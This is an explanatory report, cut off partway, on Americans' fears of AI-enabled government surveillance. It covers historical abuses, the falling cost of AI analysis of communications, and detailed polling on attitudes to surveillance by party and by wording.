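# Public fear of authoritarian AI surveillance and the case for constitutional limits in AI governance

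## What people fear, and how AI changes state surveillance

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to collect, search, link or interpret data about people, such as their faces, movements, messages and purchases. Companies and governments both use it, and governments get much of their data from companies. Public concern is mostly about governments, because they can fine, deport or jail the people they watch.

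People fear that a government will use AI to identify them, track them, predict what they will do and punish them, while the courts, legislators, journalists and officials who would normally stop it fail to. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which residents of an American city organise against immigration raids. Federal agencies match anonymous social media accounts to real names, using data they have bought legally. AI-run accounts with months of posting history join the residents' private chat groups and gather their plans. Police load names into face recognition systems before the residents' march begins, and mass arrests follow. Ball claims that all the technology in the scenario already exists, and that an administration could at least try arguing in court that current law allows it.

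Mass surveillance is the monitoring of whole populations or large groups without suspicion of any particular person, such as keeping a record of everybody's phone calls. A wiretap on one suspect is targeted surveillance. Constitutional limits are legal restraints that bind the government itself, such as rights against unreasonable searches, review by independent judges and the separation of powers. A privacy law that governs only businesses is not a constitutional limit. Power concentration happens when a small group gains control over decisions that many people and institutions used to share. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to whole societies or humanity, including harm that nobody can undo. Ball's scenario is bad but falls well short of that. Some researchers link surveillance to catastrophic risk because a government able to find every opponent early might become impossible to remove.

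### The Church Committee and the Snowden disclosures

Americans had grounds for this fear long before language models. In January 1975, weeks after the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists, the US Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that the FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters and at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies.

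Many of the targets had done nothing unlawful. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for over twenty-five years for Communist connections, although a report from the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. Under its COINTELPRO programme, FBI staff also wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and mailed him a tape with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. One FBI memorandum recommended more interviews with student radicals to "get the point across there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". This was a deliberate attempt to create what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching.

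The committee found that the abuses occurred mainly because constitutional checks "have not been applied", as quoted in the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to issue warrants. Church warned that if anyone turned the remaining surveillance machinery on Americans, there would be "no place to hide" (quoted in EFF's *Church Committee Findings*). He also warned that a dictator could use it to "impose total tyranny" (quoted in a College of Wooster student project).

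The second, more recent precedent is the NSA's bulk collection of data, which Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, exposed by giving documents to journalists in 2013. One NSA presentation from the leak ran from "Collect it All" to "Know it All". The government had been gathering Americans' telephone records in bulk since the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, the programme rested at first on a bare claim of presidential power, and then, from 2006, on a secret reinterpretation of a law that had allowed only more targeted requests. The government confirmed the programme only after Snowden's leak. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's reading of the law and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection, though the agencies can still obtain a great many phone records.

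The NSA collected more data than it could analyse. According to Ball, who worked on the Snowden reporting, the only result it could show Congress for billions of dollars in spending was the detection of one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab.

### Cost and cooperation

Practical limits, as well as law, have protected citizens from total surveillance. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a man whose car the police had tracked by GPS for 28 days, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a team of agents and several cars, so police rarely did it.

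Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, compared the hourly costs of different tracking methods. A covert tail with five cars cost $275 an hour, nearly all of it agents' pay. A GPS tracker left on a car for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour, a reduction by a factor of about 770. Location data from a phone company could cost as little as 4 cents an hour. They proposed a rule of thumb for the courts that a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy when it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, and that the law should then replace the protection that expense used to give.

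Their figures cover the cost of collecting locations but not of having someone go through the results, which was the larger obstacle when the data was words. The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance (where you went, whom you called, what you bought) from spying (what you said). Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Spying* that spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

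The other practical restraint was that surveillance programmes needed the cooperation of staff, who could refuse, leak or resign. POGO's *Secrets, Surveillance, and Scandals* recounts how an argument inside the Bush administration over one surveillance policy nearly set off a wave of resignations in 2004. Snowden was an insider who leaked. Staff can also restrain a programme by following its rules. In Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016), a former privacy official who spent seven years reviewing secret programmes from within recalls being surprised by how broad the surveillance was, and equally surprised by how seriously the people running it took the rules.

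It is doubtful, though, that the need for human cooperation limits state surveillance much. The man who ran the FBI's Intelligence Division for ten years told the Church Committee that he never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal and worried about its "flap potential", the embarrassment if it came out, but the mail opening lasted two decades. Informants were used in 83 percent of a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, against 5 percent for electronic surveillance, so the system depended on people who were willing to cooperate. On this record, human conscience prevented rather little, and it helped mainly by leading someone to eventually reveal what was happening.

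### What AI adds

The first capability AI adds to surveillance is recognition. Camera footage used to be of little use unless someone watched it. Ball points out that London is full of cameras but hardly anyone watches the footage, even when a bicycle is stolen. Software that recognises faces or number plates turns the footage into a searchable list of who was where. Schneier and Cohn describe Flock's networks of plate readers on American roads and in parking lots, and face recognition at venues such as Madison Square Garden. Voice recognition similarly attaches names to sound recordings. Microphones are already in most homes and pockets, and home assistants such as Alexa listen all the time, although Schneier says nobody is saving the conversations yet.

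The next step is linking records, since a plate number or a username reveals little on its own. Logging in to a delivery service once with a social media account can be enough to tie that account to a name and perhaps a home address. Agencies can also buy records instead of collecting them. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys information on Americans from data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. With enough linked records, investigators can search without having a suspect. Schneier gives the example of looking for every pair of phones that moved towards each other, turned off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. Because the data is stored, investigators can also search for past events.

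Linking of this sort depends more on databases than on AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the most difference in interpreting what people say. Older censorship and monitoring tools searched for particular words, which is crude and easy to get around. A language model can summarise a conversation, sort millions of them by topic and answer questions about what people meant. An official could ask who is planning to attend a protest, or whom a given person trusts with secrets. Schneier concedes that these systems miss things and make mistakes, but replies that people do too, and that a person can't be copied a million times. American officials have already tried something similar. In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic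 Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025).

Last, AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, can act on the result. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) forecasts systems that would notice someone littering or jaywalking, tie the offence to an official record, alert the authorities and impose a fine immediately. This is a prediction, like the undercover AI accounts in Ball's scenario, and there is much less evidence for it than for plate readers or data purchases. It is also the step that most directly affects cooperation, because if software compiles the list, sends the alert and issues the penalty, fewer people learn enough to object or are in a position to leak. Researchers who write about AI-enabled coups apply the same reasoning to soldiers and civil servants.

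### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Cost restrains surveillance far less than it once did, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a government wants to read everything that one million people write to each other, and each person sends 50 messages a day. At five seconds per message, reading all 50 million would take people about 69,000 hours every day, or some 8,700 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no days off. For comparison, the CIA opened an average of about 34 letters a day during its twenty-year mail-opening program.

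Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. If a message averages 50 tokens, a day's messages come to 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $250 at $0.10 per million. Current prices for small models fall on both sides of that rate. ModelIndex.ai's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a small open model from the chipmaker Nvidia at $0.02 to $0.07 per million input tokens in late November 2026, depending on the provider. For a comparable model from Xiaomi, ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives $0.063 at the cheapest provider and $0.14 from Xiaomi itself in early December. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2, according to Inferse's *Models* (2026). The table compares these prices with the cost of human readers at $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani calculated for an FBI agent.

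| Reader | Price | Cost of one day's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | $50 an hour | about $3.5 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 per million tokens | $5,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.063 to $0.14 per million tokens | $158 to $350 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | $0.02 to $0.07 per million tokens | $50 to $175 |

Even the expensive model is about 700 times cheaper than human analysts, which is close to the drop in cost from tailing someone with five cars to using a GPS tracker. The cheapest model is tens of thousands of times cheaper. For the roughly 340 million people of the United States, the reading would take about three million analysts, while the Nvidia model would cost between $17,000 and $60,000 a day.

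Some of the things the sum leaves out are minor. Providers also charge for the text a model writes, but a five-token label on every message would add only $24 to $50 at the Nvidia model's rates, and the instructions given to the model would add a little more.

Access to the messages matters far more. The calculation applies only if the government already has them in readable form. Encryption, a company's refusal to hand them over, or a court requiring a warrant can each prevent that, and cheaper tokens don't weaken any of these barriers. This is one reason legal limits become more important once the practical ones are gone.

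Errors are the other large omission. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, to take an illustrative figure, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would occupy more than 1,000 analysts. A government that cares about accuracy therefore still needs a sizeable staff and their cooperation, but one that doesn't can skip the checking and let the people flagged suffer the consequences. Even when officers follow up in person, they can cause harm by doing so. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) reports that police in Arkansas detained a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen.

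## What polls find when they ask about AI and government surveillance

Most Americans tell pollsters they oppose their government using AI to watch everyone. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 62 percent opposed letting the US government use AI "to continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 24 percent supported it. Other pollsters have asked quite different questions and found majorities on the same side. But surveillance is rarely what people fear most about AI, many would accept it for suspects, and the size of the majority depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

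### Where surveillance ranks among fears

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The researchers recruited 403 people in the US through their own online platform and asked how concerned they were about each of 16 possible harms from AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). AI used for authoritarian control came third, after misinformation and scams. Job losses were a close fourth, and participants rated the other harms clearly lower than the top three. Concentration of power came fifth, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at everything, came thirteenth.

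The definition shown to participants was broad, though, covering any "powerful entities", including governments, that use AI to spy on people, manipulate them and take away their freedoms on a huge scale. Someone who fears propaganda, or who was thinking of China, could score it as highly as someone who expects the FBI to read their messages. The result shows that people take AI-assisted tyranny seriously, but not how many of them expect it in the United States.

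Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, commissioned a far larger survey. YouGov, a polling company, questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64 percent, cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) 56 percent, and misinformation 52 percent. No other harm worried a majority, but surveillance and criminal use were among the most common of the remaining worries.

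Respondents also cited surveillance, crime and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report released on 30 September, shows the same pattern. Although 73 percent of its respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, summarized the results by saying that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

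The word "personally" may partly explain why authoritarian control ranked above job loss in one survey while surveillance ranked well below it in the other. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43 percent of people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives. Many people probably expect the harm from a police state to fall on somebody else, whereas anyone with a job can imagine losing it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two studies also measured concern differently, since Clearer Thinking averaged its strength and Anthropic counted the people who had any.

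Fear of government misuse doesn't depend on AI. Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears sampled 1,015 adults in 2025, according to Media Confidential's *What American's Really Fear Most In 2025* (2025). Corrupt government officials ranked first for the tenth year running, with 69.1 percent afraid or very afraid, according to Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025). Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) ranks government tracking of personal data tenth out of more than 65 fears, at 52.7 percent. Corporate tracking scored 50.7 percent, a terrorist attack 49.9 percent and AI replacing people at work 49.2 percent. With a margin of error of 3.6 points, those four could easily fall in a different order in another sample, but corrupt officials would still rank above them.

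Academic and nonprofit pollsters with no stake in AI policy have mostly asked about privacy in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Its panel was recruited by random sampling, unlike the volunteer panels behind most online polls. Over the next ten years, 69 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 6 percent expected a positive one. This was the most negative balance among 13 areas, including jobs, although the centre had asked about seven of the areas a few months earlier. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71 percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Neither pollster specified who would threaten privacy, so the answers mix fear of the government with fear of hackers and advertisers.

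### What people would let the government do

Several organisations commissioned polls on AI surveillance in early 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance. Morning Consult conducted the earliest on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 54 percent of respondents called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30 percent saw it as necessary for safety.

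Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult asked the question about continuous tracking on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy. On the same three days, Data for Progress (2026) polled likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, asking whether the government should be able to "compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access to ..." for analysing citizens' personal data. YouGov returned to the subject in June with *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), which did not mention AI. Respondents chose whether collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was justified to fight terrorism and crime or "an unnecessary intrusion into Americans' lives".

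| Poll | Date and sample (2026) | Practice in question | Against | For | Democrats against | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | AI-powered mass surveillance | 54% | 30% | 63% | 45% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | Continuous AI tracking of citizens | 62% | 24% | no figure | no figure |
| Data for Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Forcing AI companies to give access for analysing citizens' data | 66% | 29% | 74% | 52% |
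| YouGov | 15–18 June, 1,003 adult citizens | Collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data | 59% | 20% | 73% | 49% |

Some of the polls' sponsors had taken sides. The president and a vice president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The group's press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), overstates support for limits on surveillance. Morning Consult found that 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools and about a quarter opposed them. The figures near three-quarters come from other questions, in which 75 percent wanted human judgment in decisions to use lethal force and 76 percent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. So roughly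 one person in five was worried about AI surveillance but did not support limiting it.

News of the dispute probably affected opinion less than the timing suggests. In the ITIF poll, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. When YouGov asked its question about phone and internet data in June 2025, long before the dispute, 56 percent called the practice an unnecessary intrusion. Coverage of the dispute may have added a few points to that opposition.

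Many people who oppose mass surveillance would still let the government monitor specific suspects. In June 2026, YouGov asked when the government should be allowed to monitor different kinds of information about a citizen. For text messages, 5 percent said always, 25 percent said never, and 61 percent said only when the person is under investigation for a crime. Answers for phone calls, emails, location and bank transactions were similar. Even for face recognition in public, which doesn't require opening anything private, 52 percent wanted an investigation first and only 9 percent would always allow it. In the ITIF poll, 46 percent of respondents, and 51 percent of Republicans, said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant.

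This is close to the traditional legal rule that the state needs a reason to suspect a particular person before it searches. It gives much weaker support for bans. In YouGov's June poll, 43 percent favoured a ban on face recognition by law enforcement and 35 percent opposed it. By contrast, 81 percent wanted the government to disclose when and how it uses AI in its decisions.

Support for government monitoring of online activity depends on who is being monitored. Three-quarters of respondents found it acceptable for suspected terrorists, and 24 percent for US citizens in general. They split evenly on political activists, with 41 percent on each side. About a third accepted monitoring of people who attend protests, and 36 percent accepted it for Muslims. Apart from suspected terrorists, none of these groups is defined by suspicion of a crime. A surveillance programme that followed majority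 opinion would leave activists with doubtful protection, which is an argument for setting limits on surveillance in a constitution instead of leaving them to public opinion.

Some voters support stopping agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Data for Progress told voters that Congress was considering whether to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which it described as allowing some monitoring without a warrant. Twelve percent wanted to renew the act unchanged, 37 percent would renew it only with restrictions on buying personal data, and 37 percent would not renew it at all. The question gave no argument for the act, so the 12 percent figure probably underestimates support for renewing it unchanged.

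The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit advocacy group, polled 1,008 adults, according to MeriTalk, about the data that government agencies already hold. StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing* reports that 74 percent were concerned about the privacy and security of that data, and almost 80 percent backed measures such as requiring consent before agencies share it. Fewer than half said they knew their rights over their data. The 74 percent does not measure fear of the state, because concern about "privacy and security" can include hacking as well as abuse by officials.

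### How wording moves the answers

YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult citizens between 30 May and 3 June 2025. Only 24 percent said the collection of Americans' phone and internet data was justified, while 56 percent called it an unnecessary intrusion. But when the same people were asked whether they would "sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism", 42 percent said they would and 33 percent said they wouldn't. At least 18 percent of the sample were therefore willing to make that trade without calling the existing data collection justified.

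These answers are compatible. The trade-off question is worded as if the surveillance works, while the other question includes the word "unnecessary". Someone can think that real safety is worth giving up privacy for and also doubt that bulk data collection provides any. Still, an advocate on either side could claim public support by quoting only half of this poll.

In June 2026, 34 percent of respondents were willing to give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism and 38 percent weren't, a reversal from a year earlier. The margin of error on a change between the two polls is a little over five points, so the eight-point fall in willingness is probably real, while the five-point rise in refusal could be chance. Over the same year, acceptance of government monitoring fell for eleven of the twelve groups that YouGov asked about both times, including suspected terrorists (from 84 to 75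 percent). Part of that decline may be due to the longer list in 2026, which had twenty groups instead of twelve.

The stated purpose of surveillance also matters. In a 2019 Pew survey, 49 percent were willing to let the government gather data on everyone in the country to spot potential terrorists, according to Route Fifty's *Poll* (2019). This is mass surveillance, yet the share who accepted it was more than double the share who called phone and internet data collection justified in YouGov's recent polls. Different pollsters produced these figures seven years apart, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording.

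Data for Progress came closer to a controlled comparison by asking the same voters about two almost identical statements in favour of forcing AI companies to give the government unrestricted access to their technology. When the purpose was military operations, 39 percent agreed and 53 percent disagreed. Agreement fell to 29 percent and disagreement rose to 66 percent when the purpose was analysing citizens' data. Republicans favoured compulsion for the military by 55 to 36 percent but opposed it for citizens' data by 52 to 40. The introductions to the statements also differed, with one mentioning weapons that kill without human approval and the other mentioning location tracking and phone records.

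Majorities are largest when poll statements mention no tradeoff. In a poll by the civil liberties group ACLU (2026), 85 percent of voters, including 78 percent of Trump voters, agreed that unchecked police power "can be turned against anyone" and that people are only free if the government cannot use its power to silence or intimidate them. That statement is easy to agree with, so we learn little from the result about which checks people want or what they would give up for them.

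The ITIF poll contains a milder case. When asked only whether they agreed, 70 percent of respondents said that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and sets the conditions for warrants. The majority fell to 54 percent when the question offered the alternative that surveillance is necessary for safety. The two questions differ in substance, and the 70 percent figure reflects an opinion about what the law forbids, which is for courts to decide. The 54 percent figure is a better guide to how many people would resist AI surveillance if officials made a case for it.

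Frightening detail seems to affect people's answers less than a competing consideration does. The Clearer Thinking researchers randomly gave about half their participants a one-sentence definition of each harm and the rest a longer description with examples. For authoritarian control, the examples included a face recognition system that picked a man out of a stadium crowd in China and led to his arrest. Across all 16 harms, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. With only about 200 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that pollsters are not creating the worry just by describing the harms.

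### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats object to surveillance more than Republicans do in every poll that reports results by party, but Republicans mostly lean the same way. In the ITIF poll, 45 percent of Republicans called AI mass surveillance too dangerous and 40 percent called it necessary, effectively a tie. In YouGov's 2026 poll, Republicans called phone and internet data collection an unnecessary intrusion by 49 to 31 percent. The main exception is a ban on police use of face recognition, which 53 percent of Democrats supported. Among Republicans, 31 percent supported it and 53 percent opposed it.

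Democrats and Republicans give the most similar answers when the question is abstract. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to damage privacy and data security. In the Clearer Thinking study, concern about authoritarian control did not meaningfully correlate with being conservative or progressive.

Democrats and Republicans diverge when a question involves the people now in power. In June 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that the US government could use surveillance "to target political opponents or suppress dissent". Overall, 72 percent were concerned, almost the same share as a year earlier. Fifty-six percent of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 23 percent of Republicans. Another 38 percent of Republicans were somewhat concerned.

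Opinion also depends on which agency wants the data, mainly among Democrats. In the same poll, 29 percent of Democrats thought technology companies should always or usually hand over customer data at the FBI's request, compared with 16 percent for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. Among Republicans, the figures were 47 percent for the FBI and 46 percent for ICE. The parties were only nine points apart on requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.

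The share of Democrats who called data collection an unnecessary intrusion rose from 61 to 73 percent between YouGov's June 2025 and June 2026 polls, with Donald Trump in office throughout. The Republican share rose by five points, which is within the range of chance. These changes partly fit the idea that each party fears surveillance only when the other one runs it, but all of these polls come from Republican presidencies, so they can't show whether Republicans would become the more worried party under a Democrat. There may also be a steadier difference over policing. YouGov (2025) found that majorities of Republicans accepted government monitoring of journalists, politicians and international students, and that fewer Democrats did.

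### Government or companies

Voters have become more afraid of technology companies relative to government. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of registered voters named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35 percent in 2019, and 47 percent named big government, down from 58 percent. The poll of 1,002 voters, taken on 12–15 June 2026, had a margin of error of three points on each figure and about six points on the gap between them, so Big Tech's five-point lead is uncertain. But the 28-point swing in that gap since 2019 is far too large to be sampling error.

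Republicans and independents split about evenly on the question, and very conservative voters still considered government the bigger threat, by 11 points. The answers can reflect anything people dislike about either institution, including power bills, censorship and taxes, so the question is a poor measure of fear of surveillance. It also treats the two institutions as rivals, though they often work together on surveillance. When YouGov asked in the same month what technology companies owe their customers, 62 percent put protecting customers' data ahead of cooperating with the government against terrorism and crime, and 20 percent put cooperation first.

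Questions about trust don't settle whether people prefer AI companies or the government. Anthropic's survey found that 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, and 20 percent trusted the federal government. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a poll of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March, found the reverse order, with 47 percent trusting technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly and 37 percent trusting the US government. But YouGov asked about the use of technology in general rather than decisions about AI, and people view "technology companies" more favorably than "AI companies".

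Respondents in the February and March poll also trusted particular arms of the state more than the state as a whole. Fifty-eight percent trusted the military, 54 percent law enforcement and 42 percent intelligence agencies. Yet these are the institutions that would carry out the surveillance. Distrust of "the government" in a poll may be largely distrust of politicians, and a reform that kept elected leaders out of surveillance decisions but did not restrict the police would miss most of the danger.

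Trust drops when polls ask about surveillance. In a Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 27 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them or violating Americans' rights, while 60 percent had little or none. People seem to want somebody independent. In Anthropic's survey, 43 percent had confidence in experts, far more than had confidence in any government body or company. In the ITIF poll, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted body on AI decisions, but with only 22 percent, and a quarter of respondents did not know whom to trust.

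### Worry and priority

Poll respondents give up nothing by saying that something worries them, and those who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the others. High concern about surveillance may therefore partly reflect concern about AI in general. In the Clearer Thinking study, a single underlying level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in answers across the 16 harms. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), the memo on the ITIF poll, lists six uses of AI, from misinformation to weapons that choose their own targets. The share of respondents who were very concerned ranged only from 53 to 56 percent, and mass surveillance of Americans by the government was at the bottom of that range.

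That general concern was strong in autumn 2026. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Later that month, ABC News reported that most respondents called AI bad for society (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). A September poll found a familiar party gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considering the risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). These headline results concern AI as a whole, so the June figures remain a better guide to opinion on government surveillance.

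People's reported behavior is less dramatic than their reported feelings. In YouGov's June poll, about a quarter of respondents believed the government was monitoring their text messages. A quarter had at some point decided against posting or sending something because the government might see it, nearly the same share as in 2025. If these self-reports are accurate, the chilling effect is large, since a quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people. But only 23 percent had used an encrypted messaging app, and 45 percent had used none of the five privacy tools on YouGov's list. Forty-six percent said they would hand over their phone and computer if the government were investigating them for a crime they had not committed, and 34 percent said they would refuse.

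In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, 44 percent of respondents agreed that they would not sign up for government benefits they were entitled to if they were unsure how the government would use their data. Many of them would surely sign up anyway if they needed the money, but if even a small fraction did not, a lot of people would go without help.

People also rarely mention surveillance unprompted. When Fox News asked voters to describe their view of AI in their own words, only about 2 percent brought up privacy or regulation.

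## How people describe AI as a tool of state control in their own words

Open-ended questions show whether people think of a danger unprompted and how they imagine it happening, whereas a list of dangers only shows which ones worry them. When Fox News asked people for their view of AI in general, few mentioned privacy, possibly because the question was so broad. Roughly one person in eight mentioned surveillance when researchers asked more specific questions.

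There is fairly little evidence of how people describe AI as a tool of state control in their own words. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, while 8.4 percent used interviews.

### How often people raise it

The most detailed answers come from August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT, when researchers at Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,011 people in ten countries. *There will be less privacy, of course* (Kelley, Cornejo and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Respondents explained how they thought AI would affect privacy in the future, in about ten words on average. Coders labelled each answer in its original language, and the researchers then grouped the labels into four themes, though an answer could fit more than one.

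Surveillance and the state came up in 12 percent of answers. People wrote more often about AI exposing intimate details of their lives (31 percent) and about hackers, leaks and the amount of stored data (29 percent). The first of these themes includes intrusive companies and advertising. Five percent mentioned a lack of consent. In a separate question in the same survey, 49 percent expected AI to leave them with less privacy, though most of them were probably not thinking of the government.

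Even the 12 percent figure overstates fear of the state, because the theme would also include someone who complained only about ordinary security cameras or a voice assistant such as Alexa listening in. The researchers placed the label for governments only in this theme, so the other themes can contain few mentions of state control.

Americans were the most likely to raise the theme, at 25 percent. That is a high share for such short answers, but far below the 76 percent who told Morning Consult in 2026 that they were concerned about AI enabling unprecedented government surveillance. The surveys are nearly five years apart, but much of the gap is presumably because Morning Consult's question named the danger.

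People who had heard a great deal about AI were more likely to mention surveillance and the state than people who had heard a moderate amount, even after the researchers adjusted for country, age, gender and education. But they were less likely to mention hacking or the exposure of personal details. Respondents under 25 wrote more about hackers and less about surveillance than older respondents did. People may come to fear state control by following developments in AI, whereas having an account hacked can be enough to make someone worry about data theft.

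The largest recent source is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude chatbot to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Participants described what they wanted from AI, then said whether it could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. In response, 13.1 percent raised surveillance or privacy. More people mentioned unreliable answers (26.7 percent) and jobs (22.3 percent), while fewer mentioned existential risks such as uncontrollable AI (6.7 percent).

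The published figures don't show how many of the 13.1 percent had the state in mind, because the category combines authoritarian control and mass surveillance with privacy violations and the exploitation of data by companies. As an example, Anthropic quotes an office worker from the Netherlands who feared AI built for "ads, spying, and bland output". A separate category for democracy and political integrity came to just 3 percent.

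The interviewees had also chosen to use an AI company's product, and 67 percent of them viewed AI positively. Someone who is seriously afraid of what AI companies do with data is unlikely to have an account or confide in the chatbot. But Claude users have probably heard more about AI than most people, and in the 2021 survey, people who had heard more about AI tended to mention surveillance more often. The interviews could therefore overstate or understate how common this fear is.

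The difference between 12 and 13 percent in the two surveys is not good evidence of a trend. Unlike Anthropic, Kelley and colleagues had already steered people towards privacy. Anthropic's category also includes corporate misuse of data, which mostly fell under other themes in the earlier survey.

In early 2025, the White House asked the public an even broader question about what its AI Action Plan should include. It received 10,068 submissions, about 93 percent of them from individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to help sort them. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) describes over 90 percent of the individual comments as extremely short, negative and lacking in substance. Around 95 percent of the individual comments dealt with AI and copyright, often with its effects on artists. That leaves fewer than 500 on every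 other subject, including surveillance.

These comments are poor evidence about public fears, because only people with a particular grievance wrote in. The organisations that responded made more proposals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, read about 755 of their submissions and found frequent calls for a national privacy law and for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. The plan the White House published in July 2025 contained neither. However, privacy laws of this kind mainly govern companies, not the government.

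### The story people tell

The 2021 respondents described much the same process wherever they lived, although few described all of it. In their accounts, it starts with phones, home assistants, cameras, drones and self-driving cars constantly recording whatever happens near them. An Australian called AI "the ultimate spy", and a German wrote that "you won't know who or what is watching". Some said they felt naked, or as if they lived in a glass house.

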